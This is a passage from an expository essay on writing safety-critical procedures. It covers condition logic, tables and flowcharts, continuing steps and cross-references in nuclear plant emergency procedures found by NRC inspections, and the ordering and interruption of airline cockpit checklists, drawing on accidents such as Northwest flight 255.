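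Rules differed between plants. Boston Edison's *Writers' Guide for Emergency Operating Procedures*, for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, allows the word EXCEPT after a command. Its sample step tells operators to stop injecting water from outside sources EXCEPT from three groups of systems, the last being any that are necessary to cool the core. Boston Edison offers its samples only to show the graphics, so the engineering doesn't matter here. The word order is still risky, because the command comes first and the exception that protects the core comes last.

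AND and OR are each safe alone, but a sentence that contains both can be read in two ways. Morgenstern and colleagues illustrate this with "IF Condition A AND Condition B OR Condition C". Suppose a pump is filling a tank, and the procedure reads: "If the tank is nearly full and the drain is shut or the alarm is on, stop the pump." One reader groups the first two conditions, so the alarm alone is enough to stop the pump. Another groups the last two and stops the pump only if the tank is nearly full and either the drain is shut or the alarm is on.

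| Tank nearly full (A) | Drain shut (B) | Alarm on (C) | (A and B) or C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop | Stop |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Yes | No | No | Keep running | Keep running |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Stop** | **Keep running** |
| No | Yes | No | Keep running | Keep running |
| No | No | Yes | **Stop** | **Keep running** |
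| No | No | No | Keep running | Keep running |

The two readings agree in six rows out of eight. They differ only when the alarm is on and the tank is not nearly full. This combination could mean that the alarm is faulty or that it has detected something the level gauge has not. A crew could practise this step for years without discovering the disagreement, particularly if the trainer favours exercises in which all three conditions are true. Morgenstern and colleagues note that every reading then leads to the same action.

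A comma after "shut" would make the grouping clear on paper, but Morgenstern and colleagues expect the operator in charge to read the steps aloud, and a listener may not hear a comma. They prefer not to combine AND and OR in one step. Where this can't be avoided, they have the writer spell out the grouping, and Boston Edison calls for a table or a series of separate questions.

Pilgrim's sample entry conditions show how layout can make complex conditions easier to read. The operator starts the procedure if the water level in the reactor is too low, if the pressure there is too high, if the pressure in the surrounding containment is too high, or if the reactor needs an emergency shutdown and its power is either above 3 per cent or unknown. These conditions are hard to follow in a single sentence. Boston Edison gives each measurement its own row in a box, and the last row begins with a line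 indicating that both of the following conditions exist.

### Sentence, list, table or flowchart

One condition with one action fits in a sentence. When several conditions must all hold, a list headed "if all of these are true" lets the operator tick them off in any order. The word "all" is essential because the same list under "any" gives a different instruction.

A table is better when different combinations lead to different places. One example is the small temperature table with which Fuchs and colleagues replaced a long explanation. The operator reads the temperature in the cold leg and in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor. For each pipe there are three possibilities:

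- The temperature is at or above a limit, or it is rising.
- It is below the limit and falling.
- It is below the limit and steady.

The Fuchs table has three rows and three columns, and each of its nine cells names the next step or procedure. Three cells lead to the same emergency procedure, and the other six each lead somewhere different. Written as sentences, the table would take seven conditional steps, and the operator would have to read most of them to find the one that applied. The table also covers every possible pair of readings exactly once. A writer can check this by looking for empty or overlapping cells, which is much harder with a page of sentences.

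Tables quickly become unwieldy, however, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Three conditions make eight combinations, and six make 64. Many of these lead to the same action, so the writer can merge them, but then the reader has to work out which rows the writer merged.

A flowchart suits decisions in which the answer to one question determines the next question. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a step for restarting the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The operator should start one pump in each loop if the pumps are available and the water is far enough below boiling. An operator following the text has to remember the answer about the pumps while checking the water. The flowchart has a separate question for each condition, and the operator reaches the question about the water only after answering yes to the one about the pumps,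 so there is no need to remember the earlier answer.

They then use almost the same step to show the drawback. Suppose the question about the water comes first and the water is too close to boiling. The operator takes the "no" line. Five minutes later the water has cooled and the pumps are ready, but the operator is further down the chart and no line leads back. An operator who follows the procedure exactly will never start the pumps. Barnes and colleagues expect an experienced operator to notice, but point out that this operator would be making up for a fault in the procedure.

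They prefer the text version because "and" gives the two conditions equal status. That helps with the order of the checks, but it doesn't solve the timing problem. An operator who reads the sentence while the water is too hot will also move on, with no instruction to come back. Neither an ordinary sentence nor an ordinary flowchart provides for a condition that becomes true later.

### Steps that stay in force

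A continuous step fits badly into a numbered list, where the operator is expected to finish each step before starting the next. "Keep the water level above the red line" has no end, so the operator can either stay at that step indefinitely or tick it off and forget it.

Morgenstern and colleagues quote "Monitor the RWST level throughout this procedure" as an example of bad practice. (The RWST, or refueling water storage tank, is the first source of water for the emergency pumps.) Like Barshi and colleagues, they want the writer to say whether the operator may go on in the meantime. They also require the writer to state how often to check and what to do when the measurement reaches a given value. In their improved version, the operator checks the tank at least every five minutes and switches a pump to another supply when the low-level alarm sounds at 15 inches.

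Even a better sentence relies on somebody remembering it ten steps later. Morgenstern and colleagues therefore require a reminder for the crew outside the text, such as a live display or a board in the middle of the control room. For a step that must wait a certain time, they suggest a clock, and a pointer from the step that starts the clock to the steps that depend on it.

Another solution is to mark the steps during which a continuous instruction applies. Nassi-Shneiderman diagrams, which consist of boxes stacked or set inside one another without connecting lines, do this with a shaded bar beside those steps, so that anyone at step 9 can see that step 2 is still in force. Barnes and colleagues admired this feature but rejected the format for emergency procedures, partly because it has no good way to show a jump to another place.

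Boston Edison borrowed the idea for ordinary flowcharts. Its "override statements" are small tables with conditions under IF and actions under THEN. Shaded lines run down from both sides of each table past all the steps it governs. In the sample, if the release of radioactivity from the site approaches its limit, the crew closes the containment's vents, whichever of those steps it has reached. The guide uses a separate symbol, an octagon whose text begins "WAIT UNTIL", for a condition that must be met before the crew continues. Anyone who supervises a running machine needs to be able to tell an override, which interrupts the work, from a wait, which suspends it.

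### The low-water alarm

In 1981, a continuous step led Fuchs and colleagues to break their own rule. The original procedure applies when the storage tank is down to 150,000 gallons and its low-level alarm sounds. The operator resets two safety signals, checks that water has collected in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, and begins to recirculate water. A box headed "CAUTION" then prohibits resetting other safety signals, those on the sump valves and on the equipment that starts the diesel generators in sequence. An operator who works from top to bottom reads this after resetting the first two signals.

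Moving the box up would have been simple, except that the alarm may sound at any time while the crew is busy with steps 6 to 18. The suggested remedy works like this:

1. A note before step 6 tells the operator what to do if the alarm comes on during steps 6 to 18: remember which step is in progress, go immediately to step 19, and be sure to read the box above it.
2. Steps 6 to 18 follow.
3. The box above step 19 prohibits doing that step before the alarm and repeats the prohibition on the other signals. It also sends the operator to step 20 if steps 6 to 18 are complete and the alarm has not sounded.
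4. Step 19 resets the two signals. The operator then returns to the interrupted step or, if there is none, continues to step 20.

The rule against commands in notes and cautions appears one page earlier in the same guidelines. Here the note contains the most urgent branch in the procedure, and the box contains another. A crew that skipped both would miss the alarm's instruction, or reach step 19 in sequence and reset the signals too early.

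The routes also have a gap. If the alarm is still silent when the crew finishes step 18, the box directs the crew to step 20. If the alarm then sounds a minute later, no instruction leads back to step 19, because the note applied only to steps 6 to 18. The remedy allows for the alarm only during certain steps, but the tank can run low at any point in the procedure.

Morgenstern and colleagues made a similar mistake. They forbid action steps in notes, but they also require every IF to be followed by an IF NOT that tells the operator what to do, and they let the writer put that instruction in "the next action step or note". Two teams wrote the rule in the same year, and both broke it for a condition that did not apply at the moment of reading. This is probably because a numbered step seems meant for immediate action, so an instruction for later looks like background information and writers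 put it in a box.

The alarm can have a number if its instructions move out of the main sequence. As with the earlier example, this shows only the structure:

- **Step 6.** Start watching for the low-level alarm, and continue to step 7. IF the alarm is on at any time before the end of this procedure, THEN write down the number of the step in progress and go to step A1.
- **Step A1.** Reset the two listed signals.
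- **Step A2.** Check that the water level in the sump has risen. IF NOT, go to the procedure for diagnosing the event.
- **Step A3.** Start recirculating water from the sump.
- **Step A4.** Return to the step you wrote down.

Nobody can reach A1 just by working down the page, so the procedure no longer has to forbid doing A1 too soon. The warning about the other signals goes directly above A1 and should include the consequence of resetting them. An engineer would have to supply that consequence, because it is in neither the original nor the remedy.

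### Flowcharts in the control room

By the late 1980s, according to Barnes and colleagues, some American pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, used a flowchart to identify the event, after which the crew changed to a text procedure. Westinghouse plants used decision trees to check the six safety functions. The operator answered a few questions about each function and reached a branch that either showed the function was satisfactory or named the procedure for restoring it. Barnes and colleagues consider both good uses of the format because they are short and consist almost entirely of decisions. They advise against flowcharts for long runs of actions, where the boxes and lines take up space but add no information.

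The third and much more ambitious use was at boiling water reactors built by General Electric, where the emergency strategy requires the crew to carry out several procedures at once. In Boston Edison's sample, the crew controls the water level, the pressure and the reactor's power concurrently. Operators who tried this with text procedures had severe difficulty keeping their place, since each procedure was on its own pages and the step they needed had changed slightly since they last looked. The plants therefore printed the procedures side by side on one very large sheet, which the industry called a "big-picture" flowchart.

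The flowcharts let the operator see all the procedures together and give a better chance of finding the right place. Barnes and colleagues judge that this made the charts easier to use than the equivalent text but did not remove the difficulty of doing several tasks at once. They also say that the charts are not decision aids, although they look like them. Three or four procedures fit on one sheet only if the drawing stays simple, so the designers could not break every decision into small questions. A single box may contain a complicated conditional step much like the one in the old text.

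The charts had their own problems. The sheets were awkward in small control rooms, and the plants found complex charts hard to revise. Operators had to read the type from where they stood, even in emergency lighting, and find an entry point in the middle of a crowded drawing. Above all, a flowchart usually had less detail than the text it replaced, and Barnes and colleagues worried that newly certified operators would not understand it. Their evidence came from charts used by seven nuclear utilities, from three firms that designed them, and from examiners who had watched operators use them in licensing tests. They list no interviews with working crews, which weakens their account of what crews found hard.

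Lack of space also affected the warnings. Boston Edison's guide puts only a number in a black circle at the step and prints the full warning at the edge of the sheet. To read the warning, operators have to look away from the line they are following, find the warning among the others and then find their place again.

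## Cross-references on paper and on screen, 1982–2026

A cross-reference takes operators to another page or binder, further from their place than Pilgrim's numbered warnings did, and they may or may not have to come back. Under the NRC's 1982 guidelines, writers should keep the information for a task in one place. If they can't avoid a reference, they should tell the operator the reason for it and whether to return.

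### What the reader has to remember

An operator who leaves a procedure and intends to return has to remember which step they left, whether they had finished it, what they went to do, and where that task ends. The washing-machine procedure supplies most of this in one line: "Clean the filter as shown on page 12, then return to step 5." The line omits where on page 12 to stop, which doesn't matter if the page covers only the filter.

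After a branch to another procedure, the operator no longer needs to remember their place in the old one, but some of its instructions may still apply. If an early step says to keep checking the floor for water and a later step sends the operator to a different procedure for good, the operator can't tell whether to keep checking. The writer has to cancel the continuous step at the branch or repeat it in the new procedure.

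| Error | When the reader should return | When the reader should not return |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | The reader comes back with the wrong value or does the wrong side task. | The reader follows the wrong procedure from then on. |
| Mistake about returning | The reader never does the rest of the first procedure. | The reader goes back and repeats steps, or does steps that no longer apply. |
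| Missed warning | The reader lands on a step and does not see the warning above it. | The same, and the reader may also skip the preparations at the start of the new procedure. |

A warning belongs directly above its step, but "go to step 12" sends readers to the step itself, so they can miss the warning. Fuchs and colleagues encountered this problem with the low-water alarm and had to add an instruction to read the box above step 19. It is simpler to send readers to the warning, as in "Go to the warning above step 12."

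References inside references are even harder to follow. If page 12 refers the reader to page 30, the reader must later return first to page 12 and then to the page where they started.

HPOG considers both kinds of cross-reference so prone to error that it suggests a ban may be justified for high-risk tasks. When a writer does send the reader to another document and back, HPOG recommends a phrase such as "in accordance with", followed by a statement that the reader should return. That statement is essential, because "in accordance with" doesn't tell the reader which part of the other document to use or when to stop.

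### What inspectors found

The NRC began auditing the rewritten emergency procedures in 1984. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987), eight of the first ten plant operators it evaluated had not properly applied their own writers' guides or adequately tested their procedures. In early 1988 the NRC stopped concentrating on whether plants had kept their commitments about how to produce procedures, and looked instead at whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. It published the lessons in April 1989 as NUREG-1358. (Its own chronology counts 28 plants in that programme, while Ostrom and colleagues count 29.)

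One of the 1988 inspections was at Crystal River 3 in Florida, where the NRC (1988) reviewed 22 procedures and had staff walk through them. In the procedure for starting emergency feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, one step had its parts in the wrong order. It told the operator to "GO TO AP-380", another emergency procedure, before telling them to start high-pressure injection, the same kind of pumping that the crew at Three Mile Island had cut back. An operator who followed the step as written would go to AP-380 without starting the pumps. AP-380 also has a step for starting injection, so the operator would probably start it eventually, but the inspectors noted that the length of the delay was unknown. Both instructions were correct, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could have approved them.

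AP-380 directed the operator to switch to the ordinary cooldown procedure on hearing that a separate safety check was complete, but the procedure for that check didn't specify when the check was complete. The inspectors also pointed out that the operator might still have actions left to do in AP-380, and this branch had no instruction to return to it.

Other references at Crystal River were simply wrong or too vague:

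| Where the step sent the reader | The fault |
|---|---|
| Section 9.0 of an operating procedure | There was no Section 9.0. Several other steps referred to it too. |
| Enclosure 2, for a cooldown curve | The curve was in Enclosure 1. |
| The procedure for cooling the reactor without its main pumps | The step did not say which part to use. |
| A step on reporting requirements, after an automatic reduction in power | That step covered reactor shutdowns, not reductions in power. |
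| A further procedure, EM-308 | Operators said that they did not perform it and needed nothing from it. |

These faults could lead a crew into error, but they don't show how often that would happen. The NRC judged the procedures adequate for continued operation. During its exercises, staff made many transfers and used several procedures at once, and the inspectors saw no significant error in performance. But a walk-through is calmer than an emergency, and the staff knew inspectors were watching.

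Plants outside Florida had the same problem. After further inspections between October 1988 and September 1991, the NRC (1992) listed "excessive or incorrect transitions" among the faults it found, but did not say how many plants had them. At Connecticut Yankee, however, the NRC found that every entry, exit and transition point was correct and that operators could follow them.

At H. B. Robinson in South Carolina, the NRC (1994) followed one reference to see where it led. The procedure for an accident while handling fuel told operators to raise the water level in the spent fuel pit "in accordance with OP-019". The chain went like this:

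1. The step did not name a section of OP-019, so the operator had to work out which one applied and which of its preparations were relevant.
2. The preparations in OP-019 implied the use of four more operating procedures.
3. The section that the writer had apparently meant implied the use of another two.
4. Those documents had references of their own. The inspectors counted at least nine operating procedures and four other documents.

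An operator probably wouldn't read all 13 documents before adding water to the pit. An experienced one would know which preparations the plant had already made and skip them, but a less experienced colleague with the same page would have to guess what to leave out.

Another reference at Robinson was in the procedure for when the plant can no longer carry heat away from the reactor. It sent the operator to a single step in a general procedure, and that step was itself a cross-reference. The inspectors thought the writer should have put the information in the original procedure. They cited the plant for a violation over cross-references that could "severely hamper" the response to an accident.

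Robinson's testing could not have caught such faults. When the inspectors watched a crew try out a revised procedure, nobody followed the references into or out of it. The procedure had two columns, with the expected actions on the left and what to do if they failed on the right. The crew performed none of the revised steps in the right-hand column. A test that starts at the top and assumes every action succeeds will miss most of the places where a reader could get lost. For a reference with a return, the tester should begin at the step before it, find the destination, do the work there and come back. For a branch, the tester should also list what is unfinished or still in force when the reader leaves the old procedure, and check whether the new one deals with it.

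### Copying steps or pointing to them

Copying steps into every procedure that needs them works only while the copies stay the same. Crystal River spread the actions for three of the main responses in its own technical guidelines across other procedures, rather than writing a separate procedure for each. One of these responses covered what to do when the coolant is too close to boiling. The NRC found that this made the procedures longer but generally preserved the order and priority of the steps, although the copies had come to differ.

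AP-380 gave two sets of instructions for establishing full injection. One required the operator to ensure that at least two pumps were running. The other required starting the second pump and checking that the flow exceeded 500 gallons a minute. Only the first set was followed by a later step to balance the flow between four injection lines. The plant's procedures also differed on when to relieve the pressure in the reactor: before it exceeded 2,300 pounds per square inch, once it was above that figure, or once it was at or above it. The inspectors considered some of these differences inappropriate. The differences may have begun as harmless rewording, but an operator can't tell from the page which ones are deliberate.

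Copies of an instruction can also match and still be wrong. At Robinson, two procedures for using a backup diesel generator had attachments that told operators to verify that certain breakers were "OPEN", while the breaker panels read "OFF". A more serious error involved a pump that supplies water to the steam generators. Two documents told the crew to switch the pump to another water source when its tank was down to 10 per cent. According to an engineering report on power failures, the crew had to switch at 34 per cent, or the pump could become inoperable. Correcting only one of the documents would have left the crew with conflicting numbers.

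Suppose a step appears in six procedures and, whenever it changes, the person updating it has a 5 per cent chance of missing each copy. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six copies are correct after one change is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so about one change in four would leave at least one copy out of date. The 5 per cent is invented for illustration, but even at a much lower rate, a plant that processes hundreds of changes a month would soon accumulate outdated copies.

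References also fail when documents change, as the missing Section 9.0 shows. An operator who looks for that section will notice that it isn't there, but an outdated copy looks just like a current one. A reference to the wrong curve is equally hard to spot, because the reader finds a curve where the procedure said there would be one.

The inspectors at Crystal River criticised the inconsistent copies, but in the same report they asked for more copying. The procedure for a leaking steam generator tube sent operators elsewhere for a cooldown curve, and the inspectors wanted the curve copied into that procedure so that the crew would have fewer documents open. They also wanted the conditions for starting the reactor coolant pumps restated in the procedure for inadequate core cooling.

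Copying is best for something short that the operator needs urgently, such as a limit, a curve or a few steps, especially if it seldom changes. A reference makes more sense for a long task that changes often, or one that someone else will do away from the control room. The difficult case is a long, urgent task that changes often. I would copy it and keep the copies up to date, because the office has time to compare versions and the crew in an emergency does not.

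Maintaining the copies requires a list of where each one is. Crystal River had no document showing where its procedures used each limit that called for operator action, and it promised to produce one. The NRC found in 1989 that the Robinson plant had no process for tracing how a change to equipment or to one procedure affected the emergency procedures, and it found the same problem in 1994.

A plant can also store the shared steps once and have software insert them into each procedure before printing. This keeps the copies identical, but the text has to be right for every procedure that uses it. At Robinson, the operating procedure for changing the pump's water source was written for a pump that the crew had already stopped, while the emergency instructions had the crew change the source when the tank ran low. Anyone writing a shared step would have to decide whether the pump should be running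 during the change.

Sometimes a better layout makes the jump unnecessary. The test reactor in Idaho, like Robinson, used two columns for its emergency procedures, so the operator only had to look across the page when an action failed. In the light-bulb example that Ostrom and colleagues give, the instruction in the left column is to remove the old bulb, and the one in the right is to buy a new lamp if the bulb won't come out. But the right column doesn't include what to do after that. The next step on the left is to install a new bulb, which the new lamp may not need, so the right column should also specify where to continue.

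### Keeping the place

Placekeeping means recording which steps are done and where to resume. HPOG recommends a box to tick or a space for initials beside each step when the order is critical, when interruptions are likely or when one shift hands over to another. It advises against putting boxes beside warnings because readers could mistake the warnings for tasks. For steps that require formal verification, it recommends initials, a date and a time instead of a tick.

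At Crystal River, operators kept their place with loose sheets of paper or their fingers. When they needed several procedures at once, they said they would take them out of the binders and spread them on a desk. The pages were not stapled, so they could easily get mixed up or lost. In interviews, the operators said their placekeeping aids were good enough for using several procedures at once, but during the NRC's walk-throughs they had difficulty keeping their place between procedures. Users may therefore say they don't get lost when they do, so writers should watch them work as well as ask them.

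At Robinson, a notebook at the panel for shutting down the plant from outside the control room contained the procedures operators might need there, but there was nowhere to put them down. The NRC noted that this made it especially hard to keep track of several procedures at once.

A column of ticks shows what the operator has done, but not where to return after leaving for another procedure. The operator can record that on a line printed beside the reference: "Left at step ___, time ___." The time is useful because conditions may change before the operator returns. This record matters more when one person supervises a system alone and has no colleague to ask where they were.

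Ticks also become ambiguous when a procedure sends the reader backwards. During the trial at Robinson, the crew was switching the emergency pumps to recirculated water as a storage tank emptied. They reached step 24 with the tank at 11 per cent, but the step required a level below 9 per cent. The inspectors called this a "do loop". If the operator went back to step 21, the boxes would already be ticked, and it was unclear whether to start another pump or whether the one already running was enough. HPOG advises writers to avoid repeated steps where possible. Where steps must repeat, both HPOG and Barshi and colleagues want the writer to state when to stop. At Robinson, "wait at this step until the level is below 9 per cent" might have been enough, if the operator could read the level accurately and the pumps could safely run in the meantime.

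### Procedures on a screen

A computer-based procedure may be just an image of the paper page, or it may be software that reads the plant's instruments and works out which step applies. The inspections of 1988 and 1994 tested paper procedures. They help identify which faults a computer could remove, but they don't show how many errors crews would avoid by using computer-based procedures.

The simplest change is that references become links. Before anyone uses the procedure, the software can check that every link leads somewhere, which would have caught the missing Section 9.0. This check would not have caught the reference to Enclosure 2, because Enclosure 2 exists. A link also would not have fixed the branch that came before the instruction to start injection, and it would have let the operator leave the step faster.

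Software can also record where the operator left off, and in a chain such as the one at Robinson, it could take the operator back through each return point in reverse order. The writer would still have to mark every link as returning or not returning, which, if done correctly, is clearer than a vague word such as "per". But an automatic return restores only the operator's place in the text. If the operator left at step 7 because the water level was steady, but it is falling when they return, resuming at step 8 may be wrong. The software should show which earlier answers have changed, or the operator should check them again.

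When several procedures are open, the computer can keep the operator's place in each one, and there are no loose sheets to mix up. But the operator can still read only one at a time, and a continuous step in a hidden window is as easy to forget as one on a previous page. To prevent that, the software would have to monitor the measurement and alert the operator when it reached the limit. This might have helped at Robinson, where the tank level fell to 6.87 per cent before the crew took actions required below 9 per cent. The level was available on a computer display, but the operator was reading a small mechanical gauge.

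An automatic check is only as reliable as the signal it uses. At Three Mile Island, software connected to the relief valve's control signal would have misled operators as much as the panel light did. A computer-based procedure should therefore show which instrument it used for each answer and let the operator compare that instrument's reading with another's.

A screen can also make it harder to see the whole procedure. Robinson's operators could look across large printed flowcharts to review what they had done and plan ahead. The inspectors believed the flowcharts helped operators keep an overview substantially better than the text procedures did, even though the sheets in the simulator were smaller than the plant's own guide required. A screen that shows one step at a time would probably remove even the limited overview that operators get from leafing through pages. The designer can keep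 a small map of the procedure always in view, with the current step, the return points and any continuous steps marked. Operators would also need practice with the map. In 1988 the NRC reported that staff at another plant could not use their emergency flowcharts, partly because they seemed to misunderstand the emergency concepts behind them.

The screen may fail during the emergency it is meant to help with. A crew that switches to paper partway through needs the current version of the right procedure and a record of the point the computer had reached. Paper copies also need checking. At Robinson, the copies of one procedure in the technical library and the emergency operations facility were missing 13 of their 21 pages, although those in the control room were complete.

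## Step order and interruption in cockpit checklists, 1987–2016

The inspectors at Crystal River and Robinson found operators losing their place in procedures open in front of them. Airline pilots can miss a whole checklist, because on every flight they work through several short ones while steering the aircraft and answering the radio. One crew missed a checklist at Detroit in 1987, and the accident led researchers to study how airlines order and time the items on their checklists.

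### The missed checklist on flight 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These panels, at the back and front edges of the wing, extend to give more lift at low speed. Without that extra lift, the aircraft barely climbed. It hit a light pole and broke up, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. The checklist would have had them confirm that the flaps and slats were extended. An alert should also have sounded as the takeoff began, but the warning system had no electrical power, and the investigators could not determine why.

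The recordings show how much else the two pilots were doing:

- **8.34 pm.** The controller let them start taxiing and told them to expect runway 3C, the shortest of the three available. Their paperwork assumed one of two other runways.
- **8.35.** The controller gave them a route and a new radio frequency. The first officer repeated the route but not the frequency, and did not change it. Seconds later he turned to another radio to get the latest airport information.
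- **8.37.** The captain asked whether they could use 3C. The first officer had to check their weight against a manual.
- **During the taxi.** The captain missed a turn. The first officer called the controller, who gave them another route and repeated the frequency.
- **8.42.** The controller sent them onto the runway to wait.
- **8.44.** The controller cleared them for takeoff. The automatic throttle would not engage at first.

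Any of these could have made the crew forget the checklist, but the recordings can't show which one did. The crew had nearly two minutes between the clearance onto the runway and the clearance to take off, so they did not simply run out of time. They needed a reminder that the checklist was still undone. Reordering its items would not have helped, because the crew never started it.

Two other Northwest first officers, watching from nearby aircraft, later recalled that the flaps were extended, but the flight recorder and the wreckage showed that the flap handle had stayed in the retracted position. It was dusk and they had little reason to look closely, and they probably remembered how a departing aircraft normally looks. A pilot who glances at a lever and answers "set" can also report what he expects to see instead of the lever's actual position.

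### What researchers saw in the cockpit

In *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (1994), Degani and Wiener recall that the investigation of flight 255 showed how little attention human-performance specialists had paid to checklists. They had published a study of normal checklists in 1990, followed by a journal article in 1993. For the 1994 study, they interviewed managers and pilots at three large American airlines, attended meetings where staff designed procedures, and observed crews on more than 200 flights.

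The 1990 study described pilots who read out several items in one breath, or answered from memory without looking at the control. These habits are easy to acquire after thousands of flights, and they make interruptions more dangerous. If a controller calls between the fourth and fifth items, the pilot who returns to the checklist has to remember whether the fifth is done, and a memory of setting the flaps yesterday can feel much like a memory of setting them today.

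Some interruptions came from the airline itself. One company's marketing department wanted the captain at the cockpit door in time to say goodbye to the first-class passengers, so the first officer had to do most of the checklist for securing the aircraft alone, rather than with the captain as usual.

In 1990, Degani and Wiener recommended splitting long checklists into short groups, each covering a system or a function. After an interruption, a crew can restart a group of five items in a few seconds but may be reluctant to restart a list of 25. Degani and Wiener also wanted the final announcement that the checklist is complete to be an item on the list, so that a missing announcement would show that the crew had not finished.

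Splitting a checklist into too many segments can make crews more likely to miss items. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot's report to NASA about a new set of checklists in which the climb list had three segments and the landing list had four. The pilot had flown with 20 to 30 first officers and estimated that they completed all the checklists correctly only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The missed item was often the one confirming that the landing gear was down. This is one annoyed pilot's estimate, but the problem is plausible. The crew must remember to start each segment, so short segments help only if something reliably prompts the crew to start each one.

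The 1994 recommendations also dealt with "decoupling", Degani and Wiener's term for separating a secondary task from a critical one that would otherwise compete with it. Some airlines had crews finish the takeoff checklist before entering the runway, where they need to watch for traffic and listen to the controller. Others had a flight attendant make the announcement to passengers before takeoff. One let the pilot who was not flying do the after-takeoff checklist alone, so that the other could concentrate on the climb.

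These recommendations came from observation, interviews and accident reports. Degani and Wiener say plainly that they had not proved them by experiment.

### Four ways to order the steps

| Order | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical first | An interruption late in the list does less harm. | The item may not be ready yet, and the reader may have to jump around the panel. |
| Along the panel | Eyes and hands follow one path, which is easy to learn. | A critical control may come last because of where the designers put it. |
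| As soon as each item is possible | Work is finished before the busy part of the flight. | Early settings can go out of date. |
| Reversible before irreversible | The crew can undo a mistake. | The delay may let the harm grow. |

Putting critical items first is the same idea as ranking a reactor's safety functions, though here the threat is an interruption. If each item has a 2 per cent chance of being interrupted (an invented figure), the crew completes the first item without interruption 98 per cent of the time, but all of the first ten only 82 per cent of the time. The 1990 study also recommended following the layout of the panel, but usually putting critical items first where the two rules conflicted.

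Once an item becomes possible, the crew has a period in which to do it, which Degani and Wiener call the "window of opportunity". They cite a simulator study by Laudeman and Palmer in which crews who did tasks early in the window tended to get higher performance ratings. This doesn't prove that telling a weaker crew to start earlier would improve its performance, because good crews may already tend to get ahead of their work.

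An accident in Alaska shows the danger of leaving tasks until late in a flight. In 1990 a MarkAir Boeing 737 crashed about 7.5 miles short of the runway at Unalakleet because the captain mistakenly began the final descent five miles too early. The first officer was supposed to check the approach but was probably busy with other duties, including resetting the switches that control the cabin's air supply, a precaution for landing on gravel.

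Boeing recommended resetting the switches below 10,000 feet. MarkAir's written procedure specified below 5,000, and the captain, who had asked for it on the final approach, gave the order at about 1,700 feet. According to Degani and Wiener, the NTSB accepted that waiting had avoided a rapid change in cabin pressure, but did not think this justified the distraction. A procedure that specifies only "below 5,000 feet" lets the crew put off the task until a distraction would be most dangerous. The writer should also state the latest point at which the task may be done.

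Rules about step order can conflict. The flaps are critical for takeoff, so the crew should set them early. But the correct angle depends on the aircraft's weight and the runway, either of which may change during the taxi, as the runway did for flight 255. A crew that sets the flaps early may therefore take off with the wrong angle, but waiting for the final figures increases the risk of forgetting them altogether.

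Degani and Wiener suggest setting the flaps to a takeoff position before taxiing, even if the crew expects to change the setting later. The NTSB's calculations for flight 255 support this suggestion. On that aircraft, moving the flap handle out of the retracted position also extended the slats. With the slats partly extended and the flaps still retracted, the aircraft would have cleared the light pole by 400 to 600 feet. A provisional setting would therefore probably have saved the flight, even if the flap angle was not quite right.

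The crew needs to check the early flap setting again once the runway is final, because the lever now looks as if someone has dealt with it. The 1990 study recommended repeating critical items that new information might change. The repetition makes the checklists longer, but the first check makes sure that the flaps are out, while the second makes sure that their angle suits the runway.

A writer can settle similar clashes by asking whether it is worse to leave the step out or to do it with old information. If leaving it out is worse, the step should come early, with a later check. For airport weather, old information is worse. Degani and Wiener see no point in getting the weather too early, since it may change before the approach, and a crew that lacks it will notice when planning the landing. Conditions can also change the usual choice. On a slushy taxiway, crews may keep the flaps retracted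 to protect them from ice, so the procedure needs a firm reminder to extend them just before the runway.

**Actions that cannot be undone.** Order matters more in an emergency procedure, because the crew usually performs each item as soon as one of them reads it. One example in Degani and Wiener concerns an engine that is not starting properly:

1. The crew cuts off the fuel.
2. They turn the start selector to "GND", so that the starter keeps turning the engine.
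3. A note below this item says that if the starter has already disconnected, they should reselect GND only when the engine's speed has dropped below 20 per cent.

A crew working from top to bottom may turn the selector before reading the limit. Some pilots wrote the limit on the card by hand, in front of "GND". American regulations prohibit this, but the pilots chose the right place for the limit, which belongs in the step itself: "IF the starter has disconnected, THEN wait until engine speed is below 20 per cent before selecting GND."

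If there is time, a reversible action can also help the crew check whether they are right. A pilot can reopen a closed throttle but cannot undo the discharge of a fire extinguisher. As a fire grows, the crew has less reason to wait.

### First actions from memory

The crew of Flight 255 also faced an emergency that left no time to consult a written checklist. Half a second after liftoff, the stick shaker began to rattle the control column to warn that the wing was close to losing its lift. The aircraft hit the light pole 14 seconds after leaving the ground.

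The airline's procedure for recovering from a stall was to call for full power, call for 15 degrees of flap, and ease the control column forward. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had recognised the danger within three seconds of the alert and followed this procedure, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 350 feet. Any further delay would have reduced the margin, so only an action the captain already knew could have worked.

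A step should be memorised only if harm is likely to occur before someone can find and read the written procedure. Pilots put on oxygen masks from memory when the cabin loses pressure at high altitude, because they may have less than a minute of clear thought. They also reject a takeoff from memory, because the aircraft is running out of runway. They can use a written procedure afterwards to find the cause of the pressure loss or decide whether the aircraft can attempt another takeoff.

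The list of memorised items is short because each item needs regular practice and pilots recall less under stress. With a long list, a pilot may also remember every action but do one too soon. Once the immediate danger is under control, the crew can open the written procedure and first check that they haven't missed any memorised items.

A memorised action still depends on the crew recognising when to use it. The steering display on flight 255 showed the captain that the nose should be slightly higher, while the stick shaker indicated that it was too high. Recognition was a problem again with the 737 MAX.

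### When to leave the checklist and land

Smoke is harder to deal with because the crew has time to start a procedure but may not have time to finish it. On 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair flight 111, from New York to Geneva, smelled something unusual in the cockpit and first suspected the air conditioning. Within about four minutes they had decided to divert, and they then headed for Halifax, Canada. The aircraft was too heavy for a normal landing, so they prepared to dump fuel. A fire spreading above the cockpit ceiling disabled one system after another. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 21 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people on board.

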